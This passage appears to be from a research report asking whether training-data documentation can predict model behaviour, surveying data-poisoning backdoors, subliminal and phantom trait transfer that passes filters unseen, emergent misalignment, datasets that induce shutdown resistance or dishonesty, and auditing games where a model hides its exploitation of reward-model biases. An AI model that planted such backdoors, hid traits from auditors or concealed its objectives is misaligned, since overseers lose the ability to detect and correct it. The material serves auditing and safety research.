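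Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to train away, as with the 4chan posts, but say they lack a clear explanation. Timing also matters for other safety data. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that models benefit in ordinary use when developers introduce such data at the start of pretraining or a fifth of the way through.

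No classical dimension covers how the text in a corpus portrays AI. The corpus with aligned text and the one with misaligned text had the same web sources and the same share of synthetic data, produced by the same models. A developer could give identical answers for both in the EU template, although models trained on the aligned text chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time and those trained on the misaligned text chose it 51 percent of the time. Even a list of each subject's exact share of the corpus would count both sets of documents as text about AI.

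The experiment has several weaknesses. Choosing between two written options is much simpler than acting in the world. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once and did not use reinforcement learning, which is now standard at the leading companies. They also tested OLMo 2 7B, an existing model with different training. It chose the misaligned action 7.7 percent of the time with the same instructions, so a developer can get a low score without adding these documents.

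In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how robust such effects are in models with up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a job in which an AI sends out trading ships and must sometimes choose between following a charter of rules and making the most profit. They trained the largest model on 190 million tokens about AIs that follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favored the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time.

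The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning after changing 164 of the examples (2 percent) to favour profit. The model now followed the charter only 13 percent of the time. It still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so an auditor who only talked to the model would have missed the change.

Both sets of results can be right. Fewer than a tenth of the post-training examples that Tice and colleagues used were about safety, and those mostly concerned toxicity and dangerous requests. The rest covered subjects such as science, general chat and following instructions, so probably little of the data conflicted with what the models had learned about AI. Baines and colleagues added 164 examples that directly conflicted with what their models had learned. Even a detailed description of the pretraining corpus would not reveal those examples.

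### Dimensions with a predictable direction

The table shows what an auditor could have predicted from each property before training.

| Property of the corpus | Was the direction predictable? |
|---|---|
| Age | Mostly: models predict text worse the further it is in time from their training data, though results on particular tasks vary |
| Share of toxic text | Before post-training, yes: more toxic output. After it, the direction can reverse |
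| Quality score | For general test results, usually. For toxic output, no |
| Mix of sources | Partly: books and general web text increased toxic output, but removing a subject did not always reduce knowledge of it |
| Text about aligned AIs | Yes in the experiments of Tice and colleagues, though a little conflicting fine-tuning data may override it |
| Text about misaligned AIs | Before post-training, mostly. After it, the direction depended on when the text was added |

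Timeliness was the only dimension from the older literature that predicted the direction of an effect with any regularity, and an auditor would need to know the data's effective cut-off to use it. The experiments provide no evidence about the completeness or consistency of a developer's documents, because the researchers changed the data and not the descriptions. The mix of sources is part of provenance, but most public summaries omit each source's share of the data, which an auditor would need.

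## Planted documents and model-generated data as tests of provenance

The pretraining experiments mostly changed at least 1 percent of a corpus. Much smaller changes can also affect a model, and so can data that look harmless on every page. An auditor who judges the data by content or average quality is likely to miss both problems, so knowing where the data came from becomes important.

### A fixed number of planted documents

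Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many malicious documents it takes to change a model. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents through the training data. The documents taught a model to write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in the prompt, a kind of hidden response called a *backdoor*. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it without post-training.

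In the main comparison, 250 planted documents were enough to affect models of every size, while 100 were not reliably enough at any size. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest models trained on over 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The effect therefore did not appear to depend on the planted text's share of the training data. The models' output was normal without the trigger phrase, but its perplexity rose by more than 200 after the phrase, when a rise of 50 already means noticeably worse text.

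Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1 percent. For the largest model, that would be 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many as the 250 documents contained.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made models comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of planted examples needed. The fine-tuned models also did about as well as before on standard capability tests, so an auditor who ran only those tests would have missed the backdoor.

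It is unclear how far these results apply to the models people use. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors planted during pretraining survive post-training, and further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor. Anthropic adds that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant.

### The correctness score of a poisoned corpus

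Suppose an auditor somehow knows which documents are malicious, and counts every token in them as wrong and every other token as right. The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000. For the largest model, the simple ratio gives

correctness = 1 − 420,000 / 260,000,000,000 = 0.9999984

The table repeats the calculation for the smallest model.

| Model | Training tokens | Planted documents | Planted share of tokens | Correctness | Reliable backdoor? |
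|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 100 | 0.0014% | 99.9986% | No |
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 250 | 0.0035% | 99.9965% | Yes |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 250 | 0.00016% | 99.99984% | Yes |

The corpus with the highest correctness score produced a backdoor, while one with nearly nine times its share of planted text did not, so no threshold could separate the harmful corpora from the harmless one. In practice the scores would be even less informative, because ordinary errors on web pages would far outnumber the planted tokens. Using the lowest page score instead of the average doesn't help, since any large web crawl contains at least one completely wrong page.

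Random checks would also be unlikely to find the planted documents. If documents in the largest corpus average 1,000 tokens, it contains 260 million of them, and about one in a million is planted. An auditor who read 10,000 at random would have roughly a 1 percent chance of finding a planted one.

A record of each document's origin would be more useful. Before training, a developer could use it to find pages that anyone can edit and inspect them more closely than pages from known publishers. If someone later found one planted document, the developer could look up everything else from the same site or account. A record that gives the origin only as "Common Crawl" allows neither, and even a detailed record is less useful if the planted documents came from unrelated sites. Anthropic argues that defenders have some advantage, because attackers must choose their documents first and defenders can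 then inspect both the data and the model. Developers lose much of that advantage if they don't keep the data and a record of where it came from.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

A person who came across a page of gibberish would at least see that something was wrong with it. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect that leaves nothing for a reader to notice. They called it *subliminal learning*, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the usual procedure:

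1. Researchers give a *teacher* model an instruction, such as that it loves cats.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They fine-tune a *student* on the remaining answers, without showing it the instruction. The student starts as a copy of the model behind the teacher.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

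The student often names the teacher's animal. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the strongest results, in which a student trained on 25,800 lists of numbers named the cat 87 percent of the time. The effect also occurs when the teacher writes code or chains of reasoning.

Cloud and colleagues tried to find the trait in the data, for instance by asking other models to judge it. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that none of these methods worked, and they conclude that standard auditing of training data would miss the signal.

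Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested whether a teacher model can pass on traits that matter more than a favourite animal. They adjusted a teacher's internal activity until it cheated in nearly every game of a chess test that a model can win only by cheating. Students trained on this teacher's number lists tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model. Students trained on numbers from teachers that had not learned to cheat tried to cheat in at most 7.3 percent. However, the cheating students learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to possible next tokens, which carry more information than the finished lists.

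### The argument from shared starting weights

Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument, summarised in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026). If a teacher and student start with the same weights, then under suitable conditions, training the student on the teacher's outputs moves its weights in a direction aligned with the teacher's.

A simplified version shows why. Let *d* be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let *J* be a matrix that describes how the model's output for some prompt responds to small changes in the weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *Jd*. One training step of size *η* to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights by

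s = η JᵀJd

and the overlap between the two changes is

d · s = η |Jd|²

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves in the opposite direction to the teacher, whatever the prompt is about.

A simple model has two weights, multiplies two inputs by them and adds the results. The teacher and student both start with weights of 0, and the teacher's become 1 and 2. For the input (1, 1), the teacher's output is 3 and the student's is 0. One step with *η* = 0.1 moves both of the student's weights to 0.3. The student's output for (0, 1), an input it never trained on, also rises from 0 to 0.3, closer to the teacher's 2. If the student had started with weights of 5 and 0, its output for (1, 1) would be 5, which is too high, so the same step would lower the weights to 4.8 and −0.2. Its output for (0, 1) would fall from 0 to −0.2, further from the teacher's.

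Cloud and colleagues showed a similar effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They added three meaningless outputs to the network and trained one copy, the teacher, on the digits. They then trained a second copy with the same starting weights, the student, only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The student still learned to recognise digits.

The argument doesn't guarantee that any particular trait will transfer. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but in the main experiments the teacher only received an instruction. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for that case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity in one direction, and that training on the numbers shifts the student's activity in nearly the same direction.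 Undoing the student's shift removed more than half of the trait. Different models represent the same concept with different directions, which would explain why the effect is weak between them.

### How robust the effect is

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They found it only with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights, and only for some sizes of add-on. Feng and colleagues showed that other sizes failed partly because the training settings did not suit them. With better settings, the smallest add-ons transferred the trait most strongly. Training all the weights also transferred the trait, but needed far more data, up to a million lists.

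Nief and colleagues also found that a student model trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in its training. Without a system prompt, it mentioned them in 12.9 percent, close to the untrained model's 8.9 percent. An auditor who tests a model under a different prompt from the one used in training could therefore miss the trait.

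### Whether the effect crosses model families

If subliminal learning required a shared base model, an auditor could rule it out by checking which model generated the data and which model the developer trained on it. Early evidence suggested this would work. For instance, Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Later tests mostly found a weak effect.

| Test | Same base model | Different model families |
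|---|---|---|
| Dubiński and colleagues: accuracy at counting letters | Rose from 27.3% to 44.1% | No gain (9.8% before, 9.5% after) |
| Feng and colleagues: answers that name the cat | 57 to 80% | A few percent, from 0 in 1,000 before |
| Tang and colleagues: runs in which the student's preference exceeded that of every control | 97% | 14% |
| Tang and colleagues: median rise in the animal's probability in those runs | 35.3 points | 2.5 points |

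The middle column gives Tang and colleagues' figures for Pythia, a family of small open models, and the last column gives their figures for transfer between Pythia and OLMo. Tang and colleagues also varied the starting weights, the order of the training data, the corpus and the model's size, and found that teacher and student did not have to share any of them. But their strongest results between Pythia models often came after such long training that the student's general language ability suffered.

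The results differ when students learn from the teacher's probabilities, as the chess students did. Tang and colleagues used a version of this method in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each next token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of the 30, the teacher built from a different model had more influence than one built from the student's own base model. The signal is less hidden with this method, because the probabilities cover animal names even when the text mentions none. In a related test, transfer fell sharply when the researchers excluded those names.

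Traits also pass between model families more easily through ordinary prose. In a method called *phantom transfer*, a teacher that favours some subject answers everyday questions, and a filter removes answers that refer to the subject. In a filtered dataset from a teacher that favoured Catholicism, Feng and colleagues found that about one answer in 200 still contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". When they regenerated the data and used a different model as the filter, students named Catholicism about half as often. At least some of this transfer therefore comes from clues that a stricter filter can catch.

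A record of base models can therefore tell an auditor which datasets to examine first, but it cannot show that a dataset is safe.

### A lineage record for a synthetic dataset

*PROV-DM* (2013), part of the World Wide Web Consortium's PROV standard for recording provenance, defines three main types of thing. An *entity* is anything whose origin someone wants to describe, such as a file. An *activity* is something that happens over time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility for what happened. Standard relations connect them, such as *used*, which links an activity to an entity, and *was derived from*, which links one entity to another.

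Suppose a developer wants number puzzles to improve its assistant and hires a contractor to generate them. The contractor has a customer-service model running already, and uses it without removing its system prompt. A PROV record might contain these entries:

| Entry | Type | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Agent | Ordered the puzzles |
| Contractor | Agent | Acted on behalf of the developer |
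| Base model | Entity | Version and checksum |
| Service model | Entity | Derived from the base model and a set of customer chats |
| System prompt | Entity | "Always agree with the customer" |
| Generation | Activity | Used the service model and the system prompt; contractor responsible |
| Raw answers | Entity | 12,000 answers, produced by the generation step |
| Filtering | Activity | Used the raw answers; rule: keep only numbers |
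| Puzzle set | Entity | 10,000 lists of numbers, derived from the raw answers |
| Fine-tuning | Activity | Used the puzzle set and the base model; developer responsible |
| Assistant | Entity | Produced by the fine-tuning step |

An auditor would find the warning in the entries for the system prompt, which has nothing to do with number puzzles, and the base model, which the service model and the assistant share. The entries for the puzzle set and the filter would be reassuring, since the data are only numbers and somebody has checked them. Dubiński and colleagues list sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with users, among the traits that earlier researchers had passed on subliminally. An auditor with this record would have good reason to test whether the assistant agrees with false statements.

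The record is useful only if the contractor lists everything it used. W3C warns that a result does not necessarily derive from every entity used in making it. For example, a painting does not derive from paint that the artist mixed but never put on the canvas. A contractor could reasonably decide that the numbers do not derive from the system prompt, because it had no visible effect on them. For an auditor, a full list of what each activity used is therefore safer than a list of derivations, which requires someone to judge what had an influence.

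### What Croissant records

Croissant is a format for describing machine-learning datasets in a way that software can read. The industry consortium MLCommons maintains it. According to the Open Data Institute (ODI), more than 800,000 datasets on Hugging Face have Croissant descriptions.

Version 1.1 of Croissant, released in early 2026, uses PROV's terms. According to MLCommons (2026), a description can record the provenance of a whole dataset, a file or an individual record, which is detailed enough to trace a single planted document. But the *Croissant Format Specification* (MLCommons, 2026) does not require this provenance. Apart from technical declarations, it requires only a name, description, licence, web address, creator, publication date and list of files. It recommends version numbers and checksums, which let a reader confirm that a file is the one described. An optional extension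 covers how the creators collected, processed and sampled the data.

The table compares Croissant with the EU template on the entries that matter most in the invented record.

| Entry | Required in Croissant? | Possible in Croissant 1.1? | Asked for in the EU template? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that generated the data | No | Yes | Yes |
| System prompt it received | No | Yes, as an entity | No |
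| Base model of the generator | No | Yes, as an entity | No |
| Base model of the assistant | No | Not normally, since the description covers a dataset | Yes |

The contractor could publish a valid Croissant description of the puzzle set without mentioning any model. Under the EU template, the developer would at least have to name the service model if it were on the market, as OpenAI named three of its own models for GPT-6 Astra. The prompt would still be hidden. A repository can generate a Croissant description automatically from existing documentation, which saves work, but the description will lack any facts that nobody wrote down.

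### What provenance can tell an auditor

The letter-counting experiment by Dubiński and colleagues is the best evidence that provenance matters. They trained two student models with the same settings on answers to the same 11,000 everyday prompts. One student's training answers came from the original model, and the other's came from a version of that model trained to count letters. The student of the letter-counting model reached 44.1 percent accuracy at counting letters, while the other stayed at 26.6 percent. The two sets of answers would probably score much the same for completeness, consistency, timeliness and correctness, since they differed mainly in which model wrote them.

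No other classical dimension would have led an auditor to that difference, so provenance is the most useful of them for this purpose. But an entry that names the teacher model does not reveal its traits. Someone has to test the teacher, and even that may not be enough. Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference by training them on synthetic documents. Teachers passed on much less of the preference when it appeared at the start of each document instead of the end, although it was about as strong in the teachers themselves. In the invented record, an auditor would therefore also need to examine the customer chats behind the service model.

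Provenance records can also omit the influence of a model that wrote none of the data. In *logit-linear selection*, researchers take existing pairs of better and worse answers, score them using a model with a hidden instruction, and keep the pairs that fit the instruction best. Training on these pairs passes on the instructed trait, even to different models. If people wrote every answer, a developer could truthfully report that it used no synthetic data. A PROV record would reveal the influence only if the selection step listed the model and its instruction.

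An auditor with access to the training data can look for the trait directly. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents SALVE, a method that searches for a prompt to explain a dataset's hidden effect. SALVE recovered prompts that reflected the trait even from pairs chosen by logit-linear selection. Hadley and Gultepe found a detectable trace of the trait in how number lists would change a model's internal activity, but only when they had given the teacher the trait by directly adjusting its internal activity. These methods, like searches of whole datasets for surprising effects, need the training data, whereas a developer could publish a lineage record while keeping its data secret.

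## Predicting a model's behaviour by reading its fine-tuning data

A developer could go further than a lineage record and give auditors the fine-tuning data. The auditors could then check every statement in the documentation and find whatever it left out. If skilled readers of the data still cannot predict how the trained model will behave, even documentation with perfect scores seems insufficient to guarantee good behaviour, because it only describes the data they have already read.

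### Insecure code and outdated bird names

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model also began to misbehave on subjects unrelated to code. It argued that AI should enslave humans, acted deceptively and gave malicious advice. This effect, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave broadly, is now usually called emergent misalignment. In a talk also titled *Emergent Misalignment*, Owain Evans, one of the researchers, reported a stronger effect in the newer GPT-4.1. He suspects that the training encourages malice in one domain while nothing pushes the model to stay aligned elsewhere.

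*Emergent Misalignment and Emergent Alignment* describes a second dataset of flawed code, in which users asked for the flaws to teach security. Training on it caused no emergent misalignment, so the flawed code alone does not explain the result. An auditor who counted insecure programs would give both datasets the same bad score, although only one made the model malicious. The requests made the difference, perhaps because someone who hides flaws that nobody asked for seems to mean harm.

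Common safety tests that check only whether a model refuses harmful requests could also miss the problem. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) compared the insecure-code models with models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, and found that the insecure-code models usually still refused explicit requests for harm.

Before publication, the research team showed other researchers a long list of possible results and asked how surprising each would be. Some readers later said they had expected the actual results, since the team had deliberately trained the model to act against its users. *On Emergent Misalignment* recounts Evans's reply that the people surveyed had not expected them. The survey is better evidence than the readers' comments, which they wrote after learning the results.

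How often emergent misalignment occurs is less certain. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, also showed it after fine-tuning on several ordinary, harmless datasets. The researchers read the answers by hand and found that the usual test overcounts emergent misalignment because it includes kinds of answer that don't fit the definition.

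*Weird generalisation* is a related effect that can arise from harmless data. Later in 2025, Betley and other colleagues fine-tuned models on outdated names for birds, and the models began to behave as if it were the nineteenth century. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, count six such datasets from that work, including one of city names. Subliminal learning, in which lists of numbers pass on a trait, is more extreme because the data gives readers almost nothing to interpret.

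Fine-tuning can also have good side effects. Anthropic found that training a model on a small set of chats in which the model advised people about ethical dilemmas reduced its harmful behaviour as an agent to zero in tests. The company had not expected such a small dataset to help so much.

### The training that Anthropic removed

Researchers built the insecure-code and bird-name datasets for experiments, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a case in a commercial model. The previous model, Opus 4.7, was trained in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty" and left it out of Opus 4.8.

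After the change, performance fell in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500. Opus 4.7 finished with $10,937 at the highest effort setting and Opus 4.8 with $2,992. Anthropic explains that the newer model was easier to scam and worse at negotiating. Opus 4.8 did not show the misaligned behaviour that Opus 4.7 had shown there. The two models may differ in other ways, so the comparison does not measure how much the removed training had contributed.

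Ye and colleagues call this training a dataset and write that the side effect was discovered after deployment. Anthropic's own account gives it as an example of the effects of "training environments", which usually means tasks that a model attempts during reinforcement learning. If Anthropic used such tasks, the model wrote its answers during training, so an auditor could not have read them beforehand. Anthropic does not explain how it traced the dishonesty to this training, or how large the effect was.

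A line about the training's purpose might have helped an auditor by giving them a reason to test for dishonesty, since training a model to strike deals with hostile opponents could plausibly teach it to lie. But the card's general account of Opus 4.8's training data mentions only public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Opus 4.8*, reports less deception than in Opus 4.7 but doesn't mention the removed training.

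### Three criteria for a surprising dataset

Ye and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, automated the search for datasets with surprising side effects because people had found only a few dozen, by accident or by building each one by hand. The team collected 6,575 datasets, most of them with about 150 questions and answers.

They searched for eight behaviours: recommending self-harm, encouraging drink-driving, threatening the user, resisting shutdown, speaking as if from the nineteenth century or another past period, reacting emotionally to criticism, preferring academic careers, and siding with a superior civilisation against humanity. They judged each dataset on three criteria.

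*Elicitation* is how strongly the data cause the behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on the dataset, then asked it 75 to 96 questions. Claude Opus 4.8 scored each answer 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1 for how clearly it showed the behaviour.

elicitation = sum of the answers' scores / number of questions

To qualify, a dataset had to raise this average above the original model's 95 percent confidence interval, and at least three answers had to show some sign of the behaviour.

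*Naturalness* is how much a dataset looks like real post-training data. GPT-5.6 Terra compared pairs of datasets and chose the more realistic one in each, and the researchers converted its choices into chess-style ratings. Many of their datasets rated as highly as real data, while the insecure-code dataset usually rated far lower.

*Surprisingness* is how badly models predict a dataset's effect from reading it. Three versions of GPT-5.6 each read the dataset and chose one of the eight behaviours, and the score is the share that chose wrongly. In a second version of the test, Claude Opus 4.8 did not see the list and could name up to four possible effects.

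Only elicitation had a minimum in the final selection, so the collection includes many datasets whose effects the models predicted easily. All three versions of GPT-5.6 were wrong about 20 percent of the datasets, or roughly 1,300.

### A search in two stages

A search that uses a language model as its judge may find datasets that the judge scores highly but that aren't natural or surprising. Ye and colleagues therefore used a cheap judge, Gemma 4 31B, during the search, then rescored the results with stronger models that hadn't been used in it. They found 9,119 candidates using four methods and kept 72 percent of them.

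| Method | How it produces a dataset | Datasets kept |
|---|---|---|
| Data evolution | Language models write short descriptions of datasets, edit the most promising ones over 40 rounds, and write them out in full | 2,235 |
| Dataset policy gradient | Reinforcement learning trains a small model to rewrite real answers so that training on them encourages the behaviour | 882 |
| Phantom transfer | A teacher model with instructions to show the behaviour answers everyday questions, and filters remove the answers that reveal it | 3,454 |
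| Logit-linear selection | A model with the same instructions scores existing answers, and the researchers keep those that fit best | 4 |

The researchers then fine-tuned five other models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the datasets. The behaviour appeared in all five models for 72 percent of the datasets. Behaviours that were harder to predict carried over less often. The figure was 84 percent when the GPT-5.6 models had predicted the behaviour and 53 percent when all three had missed it.

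### How well researchers and models predicted the effects

To test human readers, Ye and colleagues recruited 25 machine-learning researchers and used 64 of the datasets, eight for each behaviour. Each participant read nine datasets and chose one of the eight behaviours for each. One of the nine was a check that openly displayed its behaviour. The team excluded the four people who got it wrong, leaving 21 participants and 168 predictions.

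The team later found that each of the 64 datasets caused at least one behaviour besides its target. They then accepted any behaviour that a dataset caused, which raised the chance of a correct guess from one in eight to about one in two. The table gives the results under both rules.

| Counted as correct | Random guessing | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any behaviour the dataset causes | 50% | 63% | 86% |
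| Only the target behaviour | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

Under the looser rule, someone who always answered that the model would resist shutdown, without reading the data, would have scored at least 67 percent and beaten the researchers, because 43 of the 64 datasets had that effect. GPT-5.6 Sol gave that answer in 64 of the 82 trials in which it missed the target, and 44 of those answers counted as correct. Ye and colleagues think that fine-tuning simply makes the small model engage with questions about shutdown instead of giving its usual stock reply.

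The stricter rule is therefore a better test of whether anyone understood the data. Under it, the researchers did only slightly better than chance, while GPT-5.6 Sol was right more than four times as often as a random guesser.

Real auditors might do better or worse than these participants. An auditor could spend days on a dataset, while the participants spent a median of 2.6 minutes per trial and saw ten examples unless they asked for more, which they did in 35 percent of trials. But the participants had a list of eight behaviours and knew that each dataset caused at least one of them, and an auditor has no such list. Without it, Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse. The best of its four guesses fully matched the target for 19 percent of the whole collection and partly matched it for another 37 percent.

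The researchers also predicted behaviour less accurately from more natural datasets, scoring 22 points above chance on the least natural third but only 7 points above chance on the most natural third.

### One dataset scored on five dimensions

Ye and colleagues print part of a dataset that made Qwen3-1.7B respond as if from the past. The dataset has 150 short questions and answers about everyday problems. The first five cover yellowing houseplant leaves, removing a stripped screw, stopping a puppy from chewing the furniture, where to keep emergency savings, and packing for two weeks. All three GPT-5.6 models failed to predict the effect.

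After training on these answers, the model put the year at around 1892 when asked, and added that the Great Fire of London had happened then. (It happened in 1666.) Six of its 81 answers showed some sign of the behaviour. None got a full score, and the published average fits four answers with 0.5 and two with 0.2:

elicitation = (4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.2) / 81 = 0.030

The original model scored 0, so this was enough to qualify, although the other 75 answers showed no sign of the behaviour.

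The table scores the dataset on five dimensions. The consistency and correctness scores cover only the first five examples. The timeliness score assumes that the advice was a month old when the researchers used it and stays valid for five years.

| Dimension | Calculation | Score | What a low score would have flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 300 of 300 questions and answers present | 1 | Missing answers |
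| Consistency | 5 of 5 examples free of contradictions | 1 | Conflicting advice |
| Timeliness | 1 − 1/60 | 0.98 | Outdated advice |
| Correctness | 5 of 5 answers reasonable | 1 | Bad advice |
| Provenance | Names the model that wrote the data | 1 | An unknown author |

An auditor who read these scores would have no reason to ask the model what year it was.

Timeliness is the most interesting of the five dimensions because it would have flagged the outdated bird names. Nineteenth-century names would score 0 with any plausible shelf life, and an auditor might then have wondered whether the model would pick up other old habits. But timeliness would have missed the household tips, which are up to date (one recommends a high-yield savings account) and still made the model place itself in the past. Correctness would have flagged the insecure code but also missed the tips.

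The provenance score depends on how much the record has to include. The EU template requires the name of the model that generated synthetic data, so "Gemma 4 31B" is a full answer. A complete record would also show an auditor what to test, because it would state that DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote and edited the description behind the dataset, and that a program chose it from about 24,000 candidates for this behaviour because a model trained on it sometimes spoke from the past.

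Such a record exists only because the researchers were looking for the effect. Anthropic did not intend to make Opus 4.7 dishonest, so even a perfect record of how it designed the business training would include no such intention.

### Replies to the argument from surprising data

Ye and colleagues chose these datasets for their side effects, so the collection cannot show how common such effects are. Data evolution alone required fine-tuning a model on about 190,000 datasets to find the 2,235 it contributed. They conclude that the earlier examples were not rare coincidences. That is fair if they mean that searching can find many more, but ordinary datasets may cause surprising behaviour much less often.

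Fine-tuning on almost any data may also produce some of the effects. Ye and colleagues later found that ordinary post-training data was enough to pass the elicitation threshold for some behaviours. For the next version of the collection, they also required each dataset to score at least three standard deviations above the average of 40 models trained on random samples of ordinary data. They had chosen the original 6,575 datasets without this rule, but they applied it to the datasets for the eight original behaviours when they compiled the new version. When they fine-tuned new models on 540 datasets from the later version, only 66 percent passed the stricter rule again.

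This weakens the claim that the chosen datasets are special, but it doesn't make documentation more useful. If ordinary data can also change a model's behaviour outside the data's subject, an auditor has even less reason to rely on a description of that subject.

Size is another limit. Ye and colleagues searched with a model of 1.7 billion parameters and about 150 examples at a time, and they tested only single answers, not long conversations. Tice and colleagues used 2.15 million conversations for post-training, and 150 household tips among that many might have no measurable effect. Small additions can still matter. In the trading-ship experiment by Baines and colleagues, 164 examples changed the behaviour of a model with 110 billion parameters, though a reader could have seen that the examples directly contradicted the model's earlier training.

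GPT-5.6 Sol named the target behaviour in 57 percent of trials, so the data must have contained some clue. Many of the side effects are therefore predictable to some extent, and the researchers' failure to predict them partly reflects their own limits as readers. Ye and colleagues hope to train models that predict side effects better.

A reader has to see enough of the data to find such clues. According to a lecture at MIT (2026), auditors often show a language model a few examples, but a dataset's effects may not be visible in individual examples. The GPT-5.6 models read whole datasets. A public summary that describes this dataset as "everyday advice, English, 150 examples" would omit whatever patterns the models used. Better automated readers would therefore strengthen the case for giving auditors the data, but would do little for people who have only the summary.

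A document can include facts that the data do not, however, so the argument that it cannot tell an auditor more than the data is not quite valid. More than half of the collection came from phantom transfer, whose filters are meant to remove every trace of the teacher's instructions from the answers, but a lineage record could quote those instructions in full. A statement of purpose, like Anthropic's sentence about business skills, can also help. The argument is stronger against dimensions that describe the content of the data, such as completeness and correctness, than against provenance.

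Documentation could also report how a model behaved after training on the data. Before using a dataset, a developer could fine-tune a small model on it, test the model and publish the results. The transfer results suggest that this would often work, at least for models up to 14 billion parameters. The developer would still have to choose which behaviours to test for, and few people would think to check whether training on household tips changes a model's answer about the current year.

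## Behaviour audits that used the training data

The readers in Ye and colleagues' experiment saw the data before learning what the model would do. Auditors often start work after the model is finished and already behaving oddly. Explaining a behaviour should be easier than predicting it, because the auditor knows what to search the data for.

### A blind audit of a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a secret aim and challenged four teams to find it. The aim was to exploit errors in reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the training. The model was first trained on synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers that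 end with a film recommendation. Further training taught it to exploit the biases and to hide that it was doing so. Hiding this served the aim because one of the supposed biases was to give much lower scores to answers that admit to flaws in the training.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes repeating the game with an AI agent, which can start afresh as often as researchers like. The agent could chat with the model, inspect its internal activity, and search the training data by meaning instead of exact wording. It found the objective in 13 percent of runs. In the others, it often failed because it stuck to its first idea. Pooling the findings of many runs raised the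 rate to 42 percent. Anthropic reports that the data search and the tools for inspecting internal activity were key to the agent's success. Anthropic had also developed the agent on this same game, so the success rates may overstate its ability.

Searching the data was more likely to work than usual here because the corpus contained documents that explicitly described the biases. An auditor who noticed too many film recommendations could search for them and find an explanation. The same approach would fail for the household tips that made a model respond as if it were in 1892, because the search would return only the tips, with no explanation of their effect.

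Methods that need no training data gave weaker results. Marks and colleagues had the model write the user's next message, or continue a passage about "the assistant". The first method revealed something about the biases in 1.2 percent of samples, and the second in 11.4 percent. When Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model from a different base, both methods failed almost completely. They got better results with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features. One feature was active both when the model exploited a bias and when it processed the synthetic documents, which connects the behaviour to its source. They don't know whether an auditor who didn't already know the answer would have noticed this feature.

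### How audit methods compare

AuditBench compares auditing methods on 56 altered models, a broader basis than a single model. The models cover 14 hidden behaviours, each trained in using four different recipes. An AI agent investigated every model with 13 sets of tools. None of the tools searched the training data, so the benchmark cannot measure what access to that data adds to an audit.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58 percent by having a second model write many openings for the target model to continue. Tools for inspecting internal activity improved results with some models and worsened them with others. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues also found that agents often ignored or misread good evidence.

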